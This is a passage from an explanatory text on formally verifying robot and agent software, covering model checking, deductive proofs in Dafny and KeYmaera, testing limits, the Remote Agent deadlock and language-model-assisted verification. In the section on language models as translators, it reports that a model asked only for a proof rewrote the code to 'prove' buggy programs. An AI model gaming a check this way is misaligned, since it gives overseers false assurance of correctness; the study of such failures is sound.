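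The rescue robot was written as a demonstration, but the satellite agents were working software that the developers had already tested in simulation and on physical test equipment. One test program deliberately inserted hardware failures. AJPF still found situations that the agent's plans did not cover. In one, the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster broke again after the agent had repaired it. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases. Unlike the wrong guard in R0, these faults were missing plans, but they were also in the part of the program that runs after something has gone wrong.

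### The robot and the hole

A property can fail even when the code has no mistake. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) checked a robot that was supposed to keep people from falling into a hole. The robot predicts the outcome of each available action and discards the actions that are worse for humans. It may bump into a person to keep them out of the hole. Earlier experiments had used small physical robots to play every role, including the humans. For AJPF, the researchers rebuilt the scenario as a 5×5 grid with a hole in the centre and the robot and two humans along one side. On each step, the robot can move to any square in a straight line, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

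The researchers proved that the robot always reaches its own target. They had also hoped to prove that the humans never fall into the hole, but that turned out to be false. In several situations the hole lies between the robot and a human who is about to fall in, and the robot would fall in itself before it reached the human.

They then proved the weaker property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in. This held for each of the two humans, which was surprising because the robot should have to choose between them if both were in danger at once. It never had to choose because whenever both humans moved together, the hole was between the robot and human 2.

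The cause was the robot's first move. The robot can't tell that the humans are in danger until they take a step, and by then it has already gone to the far corner, the safe square nearest its target. The researchers exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found that human 1 never falls in and human 2 falls in 71.875% of the time.

That figure depends on a very crude simulation and is a poor guide to the physical robots, whose success rates were quite different. The explanation is more useful. The robot goes to the far corner before anyone is in danger, and this is a weakness even though nothing in the code is mistyped and the rule for choosing between actions works as its designers intended. As with the grid robot that stops at (0,2), the designers must either change the program or accept the weaker specification.

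### An alarm acknowledged in advance

Model checking also finds such faults in industry. Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* collects 22 defects from real projects in instrumentation and control ("I&C"), many of them in the nuclear industry. Engineers draw I&C logic as a diagram of connected blocks, such as "and" gates, timers and memories. It has conditions that decide when an output switches on, but no beliefs or plans.

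One of the diagrams controls an alarm. Its requirement is that a certain condition in the plant, `criteria`, must set off the alarm. The operator has a button, `ack`, to acknowledge it. With ○ for "at the next step", the property is

□((¬alarm ∧ ¬criteria ∧ ○(criteria ∧ ¬ack)) → ○alarm)

That is, suppose the alarm is off and there is no reason for it to be on. If a reason appears at the next step while nobody is pressing the button, the alarm must be on at that step.

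The model checker NuSMV found a run in which the alarm stays off when the dangerous condition arises. In this run, the operator presses the button before there is any alarm, and the logic treats the press as an acknowledgement of an alarm that has not happened yet. The alarm then stays off even after the operator releases the button.

Pakonen does not classify the defect, but it closely resembles a dropped check. The logic should count an acknowledgement only if there is an alarm to acknowledge, but it does not test whether there is one. As with the student program that did not test whether a block was already gone, the fault has no effect as long as events come in the usual order.

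The original diagram had 65 blocks and 4.9 × 10²¹ reachable states. NuSMV can handle that many because it represents whole sets of states by logical conditions instead of visiting the states one by one. For example, a single short condition covers all states in which the button is pressed, however many there are. AJPF, by contrast, has to run the agent program to produce each state.

### What the search costs

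The number of states grows quickly with the size of the system. A system with n independent yes-or-no facts has up to 2ⁿ states, so each new fact can double the number of states to search. Researchers call this the state explosion problem. On the 3×3 grid, allowing any number of flooded squares instead of at most one raises the number of reachable pairs from 38 to 384. The diagrams in Pakonen's collection range from one with 6 blocks and 3,940 reachable states to one with 152 blocks and 2.6 × 10⁶¹.

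For program model checkers, much smaller numbers are a problem. Dennis and colleagues give these figures for a single satellite agent on an ordinary laptop:

| Failures the agent may perceive | Combined states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33 | 10 seconds |
| one thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |

The rows are not strictly comparable because they also differ in the property checked. The property for one thruster was more demanding, requiring that the agent always reach its position if the thruster is repairable. The researchers could not check the equivalent property for three thrusters because the additional assumptions made the property's automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

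The time per state also varies. A check of the agent that leads a group of satellites took over an hour for 3,333 states, about eight times as long per state as the one-thruster check. The interpreter has to run the agent's reasoning to reach each new state, and some agents reason more than others. Yang and Holvoet cite an earlier comparison in which SPIN took 65 seconds to verify a property and AJPF took 9 hours. AJPF had the advantage of checking the real code, while SPIN checked a translation of the agent program.

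The time a check takes can affect which parts of a system get verified at all. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) checked a GWENDOLEN agent that controls a vehicle in a platoon, a convoy in which each vehicle automatically follows the one in front. A joining vehicle must wait for the leader's agreement before it changes lane, so the guard of the lane-changing plan tests for the belief that the agreement has arrived. The check took about 12 hours and proved that a vehicle that never has this belief never starts to change lane. This property would fail if a programmer dropped the test from the guard.

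Checking several vehicles together with AJPF was infeasible, so Kamali and colleagues built a simplified model of the platoon, with a leader and three other vehicles, and checked it with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. The check took less than 3 seconds. The two methods complement each other, since AJPF covers the real code of one agent and Uppaal covers the timing and the messages between vehicles. The link between them was weaker than either result, because the researchers had written the Uppaal model by hand.

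They also left two procedures out of the verified agent, because AJPF could not verify any property with them included. One keeps the platoon safe when messages arrive late, and the other dissolves the platoon if the delay is too serious to recover from. This excluded the code that most needed checking, since a wrong guard can go unnoticed longest in emergency procedures.

### Searching only short runs

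Bounded model checking can reduce the amount of computation by looking only for counterexamples of at most k steps. The checker combines the initial condition, k copies of the transition relation and the negated property into one logical formula, and passes it to a solver. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values describe a counterexample. If no such values exist, there is no counterexample within k steps, but there may be a longer one.

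If R1 lacks the check, a bound of one step is enough to find the fault. If R2 lacks it instead, the only harmful run goes right, right and then down into the water on (1,2), so finding it takes a bound of at least three steps. The grid robot stops after at most four moves, so a bound of four covers everything it can do. Most systems run indefinitely and have no such obvious limit.

Short runs are often enough to expose a fault in a large system. The largest diagram in Pakonen's collection, with 784 blocks, locks a railway point (the movable rails at a junction) if it receives conflicting requests. Bounded model checking found a four-step counterexample. The point moves to end B and locks. The controller then goes offline, and maintenance staff move the point to end A by hand. The controller comes back online during conflicting requests, with "at B" still in its memory. When the conflict ends,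 the point stays locked although it should be free to move. Pakonen remarks that a person writing test cases would not easily think of this sequence of unlikely and unrelated events.

### Newer tools

Much recent work tries to combine the speed of checkers such as NuSMV with a model that reliably matches the program. Yang and Holvoet do this for vGOAL, an extension of GOAL. Their translator generates the transition system using vGOAL's own decision-making code, then passes that system to NuSMV or the probabilistic checker Storm. They prove that the translation preserves the program's behaviour and apply the method to a logistics system with three mobile robots.

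Other tools work on behaviour trees, which many robot developers now use instead of handwritten rules. A behaviour tree runs from the top at regular intervals, or "ticks". Some of its nodes test conditions, some carry out actions, and others decide which node comes next. A selector node tries its branches in order until one does not fail, much as the grid robot tries its rules. A condition node acts as a guard, and a developer can invert it or leave it out in the same way. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) describes a tool that turns a tree into a formal model. Developers can check this model offline and also run it, connected to the robot's sensors and motors.

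In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation the search needs by treating a whole tick as a single transition. In a simple model, each visit to a node is a separate transition, so a tree with 100 nodes can need over 100 transitions for one tick. For a small drone example, two ticks take 15 transitions in the simple model and 2 in theirs. They compared BehaVerify with another tool on trees of up to 2,055 nodes. In a drone model from a different tool, BehaVerify found a previously unreported violation of the battery's priority. It can also generate Python code for the robot from the file it checks, which makes the model and the program less likely to differ.

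These results show that exhaustive search can now handle large decision-making programs, at least when every variable has a limited range. They do not extend to a complete robot with all its communication and timing. In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) consider exhaustive search impractical for such systems. Their tool covers complete robots built on ROS 2, a common software framework, and uses statistical model checking, which simulates random runs until there is enough evidence for or against the property. It found problems in a model of a robot arm in less than a second, and its running time grew in proportion to the size of the model instead of exponentially.

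However, a statistical search can miss rare events, as Henkel and colleagues acknowledge. With the earlier figures for R0, a dropped check makes a difference on one step in 80,000. If each step is independent, a simulation of 10,000 steps has an 88% chance of including no such step. Statistical checking is therefore weakest on silent faults in emergency rules, which an exhaustive search finds as easily as any other fault.

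An exhaustive search proves a result only for the sizes it covers. All the models in *BehaVerify* limit the range of their variables, such as drone coordinates from 0 to 19, and a result for that grid proves nothing about a larger one. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* describes an earlier study of an inspection rover in which a model checker could not verify the route planner's requirements on grids larger than 4×4. The researchers switched to a proof-based method that covered grids of any size, but they had to apply it to a simplified version of the planner.

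## Deductive verification: proving that each rule keeps the agent safe

Deductive verification can cover grids of any size because it treats the robot's position and the water's location as unknowns. A tool turns each rule into a logical formula about these unknowns, and a solver tries to prove the formula true for all their values.

### A contract for one step

To write the formulas, the tool needs a statement of what the code is supposed to achieve. A precondition is what must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. The usual notation is the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the code C runs, Q is true afterwards. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the example {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1}.

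For one step of the grid robot, the precondition and the postcondition are both that the robot is on a dry square. Here is the step in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. `requires` marks a precondition, `ensures` marks a postcondition, `!` means "not" and `&&` means "and".

```
method Step(flooded: (int, int) -> bool, r: int, c: int)
  returns (r2: int, c2: int)
  requires !flooded(r, c)
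  ensures  !flooded(r2, c2)
{
  if c < 2 && !flooded(r, c+1) { return r, c+1; }  // R1
  if r < 2 && !flooded(r+1, c) { return r+1, c; }  // R2
  return r, c;                                     // R3
}
```

The robot starts the step at row `r`, column `c` and ends it at row `r2`, column `c2`. The function `flooded` can mark any number of squares as flooded, in any pattern.

As Dafny's tutorial explains, the postcondition must hold wherever the method can return. This method returns in three places, one for each rule, so Dafny has three formulas to prove, called verification conditions.

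### Turning R1 into a formula

The formula for R1 takes four steps:

1. Start with the postcondition, ¬flooded(r2, c2).
2. R1 returns row r and column c + 1, so put these in place of r2 and c2. The postcondition becomes ¬flooded(r, c+1).
3. Collect the facts that hold when R1 returns. These are the precondition, ¬flooded(r, c), and the guard, c < 2 ∧ ¬flooded(r, c+1).
4. Join the facts to the postcondition with an arrow.

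The result is

¬flooded(r, c) ∧ c < 2 ∧ ¬flooded(r, c+1) → ¬flooded(r, c+1)

The formula means that if the robot is on a dry square and there is an unflooded square to its right, the robot is on dry ground after moving there. The formula is true because its conclusion is also one of its conditions.

The substitution in step 2 is the general rule for assignments in *SE 504 Formal Methods and Models*, a University of Scranton course on program proofs. In the course's rule for an "if" with an "else", the first branch is proved assuming that the guard is true, and the second assuming that it is false. R2 is the "else" of R1, so its formula adds the condition that R1's guard was false, but otherwise has the same form as R1's. R3 leaves the robot where it is, so the precondition is enough to prove that R3 keeps it safe.

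Dafny passes the formulas to an automatic solver called Z3, which looks for values that would make them false. To make R1's formula false, the square on the right would have to be both dry and flooded. No square can be both, so Z3 proves the formula.

### The same formula with a faulty guard

If a programmer drops the "not" from R1, the guard becomes c < 2 ∧ flooded(r, c+1), and the formula changes to

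¬flooded(r, c) ∧ c < 2 ∧ flooded(r, c+1) → ¬flooded(r, c+1)

Now the conclusion contradicts one of the conditions. The formula is false whenever the square to the right exists and is flooded. The solver can return a counterexample such as r = 0, c = 0, with (0,0) dry and (0,1) flooded.

With a dropped check, the condition about the water disappears:

¬flooded(r, c) ∧ c < 2 → ¬flooded(r, c+1)

The same values make this formula false. A single bad case, however rare, refutes either formula, so a missing "not" is as easy to find in the emergency rule R0 as in R1.

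This counterexample is a single state, whereas a model checker's also shows a run leading to the state. The solver could also have returned the robot at (1,1) with water on (1,2), although the robot with the dropped negation never reaches (1,1) in that world. It could even have put the robot in row 57, because the contract doesn't limit the rows.

### From one step to the whole run

The contract covers only one step, so we use an invariant to prove □¬in_water, which is about every step. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that each pass through a loop keeps true. According to its documentation, Dafny requires a proof that each invariant holds before the loop begins and again at the end of every pass. For the grid robot, the invariant is "the robot is on a dry square". This is true at the start, and the contract of `Step` guarantees that each step keeps it true.

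Some true properties are harder to prove because they are not invariants by themselves. For example, row plus column never exceeds 4 in any run, which limits the robot to four moves. But if the tool assumes only that r + c ≤ 4, the solver can choose r = 3 and c = 1, where R1 can still fire and raise the sum to 5. This is not a fault in the program, since the robot never reaches row 3. The proof needs a second invariant, that neither r nor c exceeds 2. Dafny can prove this one because each rule checks that there is a next square before moving, and the limit on the sum follows from it.

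A proof of this kind establishes what course material from the University of Toronto calls partial correctness: if the precondition is true and the code halts, the postcondition is true. It does not show that the code halts. To prove that a loop ends, a programmer supplies a whole number that falls on every pass and cannot go below zero. For the robot's moves, 4 − (r + c) works. This proves that the robot eventually stops moving, but not that it stops at the target.

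### When a proof fails

A solver can prove a formula, refute it with a counterexample, or fail to decide, usually because it runs out of time. No solver can avoid such failures entirely, because no automatic method can settle every statement about programs.

Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, works through a correct program that Dafny cannot verify without two additional facts, or lemmas. The program adds 1 to every number in a list and returns the average, which should be the old average plus 1. The first lemma is that adding 1 to each of n numbers adds n to their sum, which takes a proof by induction. The second is that (a + n)/n = a/n + 1, which is easy for a person but which Dafny does not prove automatically when n is unknown.

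Dafny reports an error whenever it cannot prove a goal, even if the code is correct. The cause may be a fault in the code, a missing invariant or a missing lemma, and the programmer has to find out which.

One way to settle the question is to prove that the program is wrong. Lahiri's method leaves the code unchanged, adds the suspected bad case to the precondition and negates the postcondition. For the faulty R1, the new precondition is that the square on the right exists and is flooded, and the new postcondition is that the robot ends up in water. If Dafny proves this, the original contract fails in every such case. The new precondition must be possible to satisfy, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Ordinary proofs carry the same risk. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) gives an example in which a mistaken postcondition lets Dafny prove a plainly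 false statement. By default, Dafny gives no warning.

### Any size of grid, but more work

Replacing the 2 in R1 and R2 with n − 1 gives a proof for a grid of any size. The solver still has to check only three formulas, however large n is. The depth of a fault doesn't matter either, because a deductive tool considers a single step from any state that the invariant allows. It can find the dropped check in R2 by starting in the corner, whereas bounded model checking took three steps to expose it.

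Deductive verification takes a lot of human work. A model checker searches automatically, but someone has to give a deductive verifier contracts for the parts of the program, invariants for its loops and often lemmas. The grid robot is too simple to show how much work this can take. Ding and colleagues cite a verified file system that took several researchers about a year and a half, and controllers for computer clusters with 4.5 to 7.4 times as much proof as code.

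### A surgical robot with an unsafe corner

*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) illustrates both the benefit and the drawback of deductive verification. The paper examines a robot for surgery at the base of the skull, in which the surgeon and the robot hold the tool together. Before the operation, the surgeon marks off a safe region with flat boundaries. The robot lets the tool move freely in the middle of the region, resists it near a boundary and should stop it at the boundary.

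In Medical Xpress' *Technique finds software bugs in surgical robots and helps developers fix flaws* (2013), Kouskoulas says that the robot and its control algorithm had been tested extensively, including on cadavers, but according to the original paper, the cadaver experiment used an earlier control law. That law kept the tool inside but slowed it in every direction near the boundary, even when the surgeon was pulling it back to safety. The developers then wrote a new law, which resisted only movement perpendicular to the boundary and turned out to be unsafe. They had noticed that it behaved irregularly where boundaries met at acute angles, but did not know whether this mattered in practice.

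The new law changes the tool's velocity v to

v − (1 − d/D)(v · n) n

where d is the distance to the boundary, D is the width of the zone in which the robot resists, and n is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the boundary into the safe region. The product v · n is the speed along that arrow. At the edge of the zone, where d = D, nothing changes. At the boundary, where d = 0, the law removes all movement towards it. If there are several boundaries, the robot applies the law for one after another.

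Positions and speeds here are real numbers, so there is no finite list of states to search. The researchers used KeYmaera and KeYmaeraD, provers for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. They first proved that the robot was safe with one boundary, assuming that it reacted instantly. Then they allowed for its actual delay of up to 18.2 milliseconds, which meant that a fast tool could cross the whole resistance zone between two decisions. They redesigned the algorithm to predict the tool's path and proved the new version safe with one boundary.

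The proof for several boundaries failed, and the attempt produced a counterexample. When two boundaries meet at an acute angle, the correction for one can push the tool through the other. Suppose the first boundary is a floor along the x-axis, the second is a wall that rises from the origin at 45 degrees, and the safe region is the wedge between them. The tool is at the tip of the wedge, and the surgeon pushes it left and down with velocity (−1, −2). The correction for the floor removes the downward part and leaves (−1, 0), which points into the wall. The correction for the wall then removes the part perpendicular to the wall and leaves (−0.5, −0.5), which moves the tool along the wall and out through the floor.

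The final design instead multiplies the whole velocity by a number between 0 and 1, so a later correction can slow the tool further but cannot turn it in a new direction. The robot applies the resistance only when the tool is mainly moving towards a boundary, to avoid the sluggishness of the earlier law.

Kouskoulas and colleagues proved this design safe for any number of boundaries at any angles. They had earlier verified versions with a fixed number, such as three, but a surgeon who wanted a fourth would have needed a new proof. The general proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps. It needed a script written by hand, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check the proof. It covers a model of the algorithm and the robot's motion, with simplified force controls, but not the program code on the robot.

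### A robot that stops near obstacles

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used both AJPF and Dafny on a much smaller problem. Their four-wheeled robot inspects a nuclear waste store. Its navigation software is too complex to verify, so they added a separate safety agent whose only job is to stop the robot immediately if an obstacle is within 5 cm. The agent is a GWENDOLEN program with a single plan. When the agent comes to believe `too_close`, it sends a stop signal and records that it has stopped.

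AJPF checked the agent's reasoning. The property was

□(**B** too_close → ◇**B** stopped)

This is weaker than the requirement. The property language has no operator for "at the next step", so "immediately" became "eventually". The environment printed in the paper, which supplies the sensor reports for the check, generates the belief `stopped` at random but never generates `too_close`. If the researchers used it in this form, the agent never believed that it was too close, and the property was true for that reason alone.

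Benjumea and colleagues used Dafny to check the logic of the software that carries out the stop. This small Python program passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but sends zero instead if the agent has asked for a stop. They rewrote its logic in Dafny with two postconditions: after a stop request the output is zero, and otherwise it is the original command. Dafny proved all three verification conditions automatically. The proof would fail if someone inverted the "if" in this model, a fault that would make the robot drive on after a stop request and stand still the rest of the time.

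The paper gives no running times or working hours, but the proofs themselves probably took little effort because they cover so little. Dafny verified a handwritten model of about 25 lines, not the Python program itself. The model has no loops, so it needs no invariants. The comparison that decides whether an obstacle is within 5 cm is in a Java program that neither tool checked, so both proofs would still hold if its "less than" were changed to "greater than".

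The researchers also tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory, where they moved obstacles into its path, and it stopped every time. These tests did run the Java comparison. Benjumea and colleagues point out, though, that stopping is not always safe, for example if the robot stops next to a hazard.

### Language models as translators

Much of the labour in Safe-ROS was translation: from English into logic, and from Python into Dafny. Lahiri gives the second job to a language model, along with the search for a proof. The system takes a Python function and a specification written as a Python assertion, and works in stages:

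1. The model defines the library functions in Dafny and derives preconditions from the documentation, without seeing the specification.
2. It translates the program, quoting the original Python for each line that comes from it. The only feedback at this stage is about syntax and types.
3. It translates the specification and searches for a proof. It may add lemmas and invariants, but an automatic check rejects any change to the program, the preconditions or the specification.

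The restrictions are needed because a model asked only to produce a proof will change the problem to get one. Without them, a model using Dafny "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In more than half of the false proofs, it had rewritten the code.

Lahiri tested the staged system on 103 correct programs and 103 buggy ones, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second version translates the Python into C and uses CBMC, a bounded model checker, to search for a failing run.

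| Tool and task | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, prove the program correct | 72 of 103 correct programs | 5 buggy programs proved |
| Dafny, prove the program wrong | 47 of 103 buggy programs | 6 correct programs refuted |
| CBMC, find a failing run | 65 of 103 buggy programs | 7 correct programs refuted |

When Lahiri asked the model to judge the programs without a proof, it wrongly rejected 56 of the 103 correct ones. Requiring a proof removes most of these false alarms but leaves many faults undetected. The programs have a median length of seven lines, and most of the buggy ones are separate attempts at the same task rather than copies with one condition changed. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how many dropped negations the system would find.

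Dafny had checked every proof, so the wrong verdicts came from the translation, the specifications or the test data. All six false alarms were real failures of the Python code on inputs that the documentation had not excluded, such as a negative modulus. Five programs labelled buggy passed. Three of them passed because the model had assumed too much about the input. The fourth was mislabelled, since it failed only on inputs that its documentation ruled out. The fifth returned 1 more than the largest number in a list. Its specification required the maximum, but the model had defined "maximum" by copying the program's own loop, so the specification contained the same fault.

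FM-Agent, a system by Ding and colleagues, tries to avoid copying faults in this way by deriving each function's specification mainly from the code that calls it. Their example is a function in a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude Code. The function checks whether a word is a C keyword, and to save time it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 characters. The list omits "n", so the compiler fails to recognise `nullptr`. A specification derived from the function itself treated the list as a requirement, which made the fault look correct. The specification derived from its callers required the function to recognise every keyword.

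FM-Agent's preconditions and postconditions are in English, and the model itself checks whether the code satisfies them. It works through a function in the style of a Hoare proof, writing down what is true after each block of code. In a preliminary trial, Claude Code correctly predicted the results of small functions in 438 of 444 cases. Even a low error rate produces many false alarms in a large system, so FM-Agent also tries to write a test that triggers each suspected bug. It makes at most ten attempts and reports the bug only if one succeeds.

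The system found 522 new bugs in four programs totaling 277,000 lines of code, including 339 in the C compiler. A simpler version, which derived specifications from the functions themselves and left out the step-by-step reasoning, found 57 in the compiler. The four analyses took about two days and used 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

Ding and colleagues give no rate of false alarms. FM-Agent's confirmation of faults in the compiler is fairly strong, because it can compare the compiler's output with that of an established compiler. Without such a reference, it compares the result with its own specification, which may be wrong. It can optionally pass precise conditions to a solver, but its verdicts are not formal proofs, and a function may still be faulty even if FM-Agent reports nothing about it.

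*MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves less to the model's judgement. It works in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The formal specification is fixed from the start. Several copies of a language model write the code, test it and try to prove it correct, while another coordinates them. A copy can reject a statement as false only by proving the opposite or constructing a counterexample in Lean. A model still judges whether the code uses the requested algorithm and runs fast enough.

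One of their benchmarks consists of 600 verification conditions from existing software projects. With Claude Opus 5, the system proved 589 and refuted the other 11. All the refutations were valid proofs, but only two concerned faulty programs, which contained deliberate errors to demonstrate counterexamples. The other nine conditions were false because of mistakes in translating them into Lean. In one, a missing pair of parentheses had turned (n − A) ≫ 2 into n − (A ≫ 2), where ≫ shifts a number's binary digits to the right.

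The system also caught a fault in its own code. One task was to implement push–relabel, a standard algorithm for finding the maximum flow through a network. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both wrote the textbook version, which passed all the tests the testing model devised. The system then failed to prove some of the verification conditions, and one of the copies found a network on which the code violated the specification. The network listed the same connection twice, a case the specification treated differently from the textbook definition. The coordinator sent the counterexample to the copy that had written the code, and with Opus 5 the system proved the repaired version correct.

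## Why tests miss these faults

A program can pass every test its developers devise, as the push–relabel code did, and still be wrong. How easily this happens depends on how often the fault shows. If one run exposes a fault with probability q, then N independent runs all miss it with probability

(1 − q)ᴺ

When q is small, it takes about 3/q runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. For the grid robot, suppose that the eight worlds are equally likely, the alarm sounds in one run in 1,000, and the refuge is flooded in a tenth of those runs.

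| Fault | What the tester sees | Chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without "not" | robot ends in the wrong place | 1 | 1 |
| R1 without its check | robot enters water | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| R0 without "not" | robot responds wrongly to an alarm | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| R0 without "not" | robot enters water | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

After 1,000 runs there is still a 37% chance that no alarm has sounded and the inverted emergency rule has behaved exactly like the correct one. At one run a minute, 30,000 runs take three weeks. By the same arithmetic, a tester who has seen a robot complete 3,000 runs without a failure can say with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about one run in 1,000.

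These figures assume the tester waits for the alarm. A tester who sets it off by hand sees the robot respond wrongly on the first run, and one who also floods the refuge sees it drive into the water. The large numbers therefore apply to situations that nobody thought to set up. Most developers would think to test an alarm, but they are much less likely to think of one task interrupting another at a particular instant, which is what stopped a NASA program called Remote Agent.

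### A deadlock in flight

Remote Agent was an AI program that took control of the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. One part made plans, another diagnosed failures, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked parts of the Executive with the model checker SPIN, first in 1997 and again after something went wrong in space.

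A task in the Executive may need some property of the spacecraft to hold, for example that a camera is on. The task locks this property in a table so that no other task can turn the camera off. A background process compares the table with the actual state of the spacecraft. If a locked property has stopped holding, the process must interrupt the tasks that rely on it. In 1997 the researchers checked that every task releases its locks before it ends, and that a broken property always has consequences:

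□(property_broken → ◇tasks_informed)

They found five errors. Four were timing errors that violated one of these requirements, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The programmers of Remote Agent thought they would probably not have found the errors otherwise. Each SPIN search took at most 20 seconds, but writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, because the researchers had to reduce some 3,000 lines of LISP to 500 lines in SPIN's own language by hand. The verification took another week.

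One of the timing errors was in the background process. This process sleeps when it has nothing to do, and a signal wakes it when something changes. Each signal also adds 1 to a counter, so that the process can tell whether anything happened while it was busy. The error trace went like this:

1. The process finishes its work and compares the counter with the value it last recorded. The two are equal, so it decides to sleep.
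2. Before it falls asleep, another part of the software sends a signal. The counter goes up, but the signal has no effect on a process that is still awake.
3. The process carries on from where it was. It has already compared the counters and does not do so again.
4. It goes to sleep and misses the change.

The fix is for the process to do the comparison and go to sleep within one critical section, a stretch of code during which no other task may run. A signal can then come only before the comparison, in which case the counter shows it, or after the process is asleep, in which case the signal wakes it.

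Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. The next morning, with 70% of its objectives met, the Executive stopped carrying out commands because another part of its code had the same gap between comparing and falling asleep. Two tasks there took turns waking each other. The first missed its signal and slept, and the second then waited for a signal that only the first could send. Each waited for the other indefinitely, which is called deadlock.

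Over 18 months of testing, the engineers had found between 100 and 200 bugs, mostly on simple simulators. The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system tests or in thousands of runs on the ground. Havelund and colleagues explain that testers do not control when the computer switches between tasks, which depends on the operating system and on whatever else is running. Nobody knew q, and it may have been quite different in flight than on the ground. If so, more hours of the same tests might not have helped. A model checker tries every possible switch, however unlikely.

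The flight engineers traced the fault within a day, using data from the spacecraft. On Friday they gave the source code to Havelund and colleagues as a challenge, without saying where the fault was. One group read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and on Saturday passed them to a second group without saying what it suspected. By Sunday morning the second group had written a small model in Java and found the deadlock using an early version of Java PathFinder, which translated Java into SPIN's language.

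The experiment was only partly blind, because members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997 and knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive. It still shows that modelling takes much less work once someone has a suspicion to check. Simplifying the suspect code enough for the search took about two hours.

The programmers wrote the faulty code after the first check, so that check could not have prevented the failure. The engineers prepared a repair, but the mission team decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again.

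The deadlock was a timing fault. The program made the right comparison and got a correct result, but the result was out of date by the time the program acted on it. The grid robot runs only one task, so it could not have this kind of fault. Like the missing "not" in R0, however, the deadlock appears only in rare circumstances.

### Counting the paths through an agent program

Testers can choose tests that cover the program systematically instead of waiting for rare events. The strictest common standard requires a test of every path, meaning every sequence of steps the program can take from start to finish. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated how many paths belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs have.

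The number of ways an agent program can run depends mostly on how the agent deals with failure. When a plan fails, a typical BDI agent tries another plan for the same goal. Take a goal with two plans, A and B, each consisting of one action. Without retrying, the agent can succeed in two ways. Retrying raises this to four, because A can also fail before B succeeds, and B can fail before A succeeds.

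A larger goal might also have two plans, each with two of these small goals and an action before, between and after them. With retrying, each plan has 4 × 4 = 16 ways to succeed and 31 ways to fail. The goal can succeed at the first attempt in 2 × 16 = 32 ways and at the second in 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways, for a total of 1,024. Adding another level of the same kind gives a program with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions.

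| Goal | Ways to succeed without retrying | Ways to succeed with retrying |
|---|---|---|
| small goal | 2 | 4 |
| goal one level up | 8 | 1,024 |
| goal of the whole program | 128 | 6.33 × 10¹² |

Although this program is small, covering its successful paths at a million tests a second would take more than two months, and it has nearly three times as many failing paths.

Retrying also makes the agent more reliable. Winikoff and Cranefield calculate that in a program with 91 goals, where each action fails 5% of the time, the main goal fails in 72% of runs without retrying and in 0.81% with it. Most of the paths that retrying adds involve several failures in a row, so an ordinary run seldom takes any one of them. Like the emergency rule, the code that handles failures runs least often.

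Winikoff and Cranefield defend testing every path on the grounds that an agent's history matters. A plan may work as a first attempt but go wrong after another plan has failed halfway and left the world in a different state. AJPF found a fault of this sort in the satellite agents, whose plans did not cover a thruster that broke again after a repair.

In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) reaches a milder conclusion using a weaker standard, branch coverage, which requires only each outcome of every decision to occur in at least one test. For the program with 62 actions, 141 tests are enough, which is quite feasible. An ordinary program with 62 statements and a typical number of error handlers needs at most 122. Agent programs needed more tests than ordinary ones at three of the four sizes compared, and far fewer at the other. However, Winikoff stresses that branch coverage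 is generally considered a minimum.

Meeting that minimum can fail to reveal a dropped check. Suppose R1 has lost its check and the tester runs the grid robot once, on a dry grid. R1 fires at (0,0) and (0,1) but not at (0,2). R2 fires at (0,2) and (1,2) but not at the target, where R3 stops the robot. Every rule has fired, each movement rule's guard has been both true and false, and the robot has arrived. The test has achieved full branch coverage of the three rules but missed the fault, because a test can't cover a condition that is missing from the program.

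### Running a line without checking it

Coverage also has a weakness with conditions that are in the program. It records that the tests ran a piece of code, but not whether they would have noticed if it had done the wrong thing. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, measured the difference. Their tool takes a decision that the tests reach, forces it to go the other way, and runs those tests again. If they all still pass, they ran the decision without checking it.

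Their example is a function that decides whether two intervals are adjacent, which means that they touch but do not overlap. Its condition has the form

(the first ends where the second starts ∨ the second ends where the first starts) ∧ ¬overlap

where ∨ means "or". The existing test uses two pairs of intervals. The function should return true for 0–10 and 10–20, which touch, and false for 0–10 and 5–20, which overlap. Now force the first part of the condition to be true every time. The function still gives the right answer for both pairs, because the second pair overlaps and so the last part of the condition makes the result false anyway.

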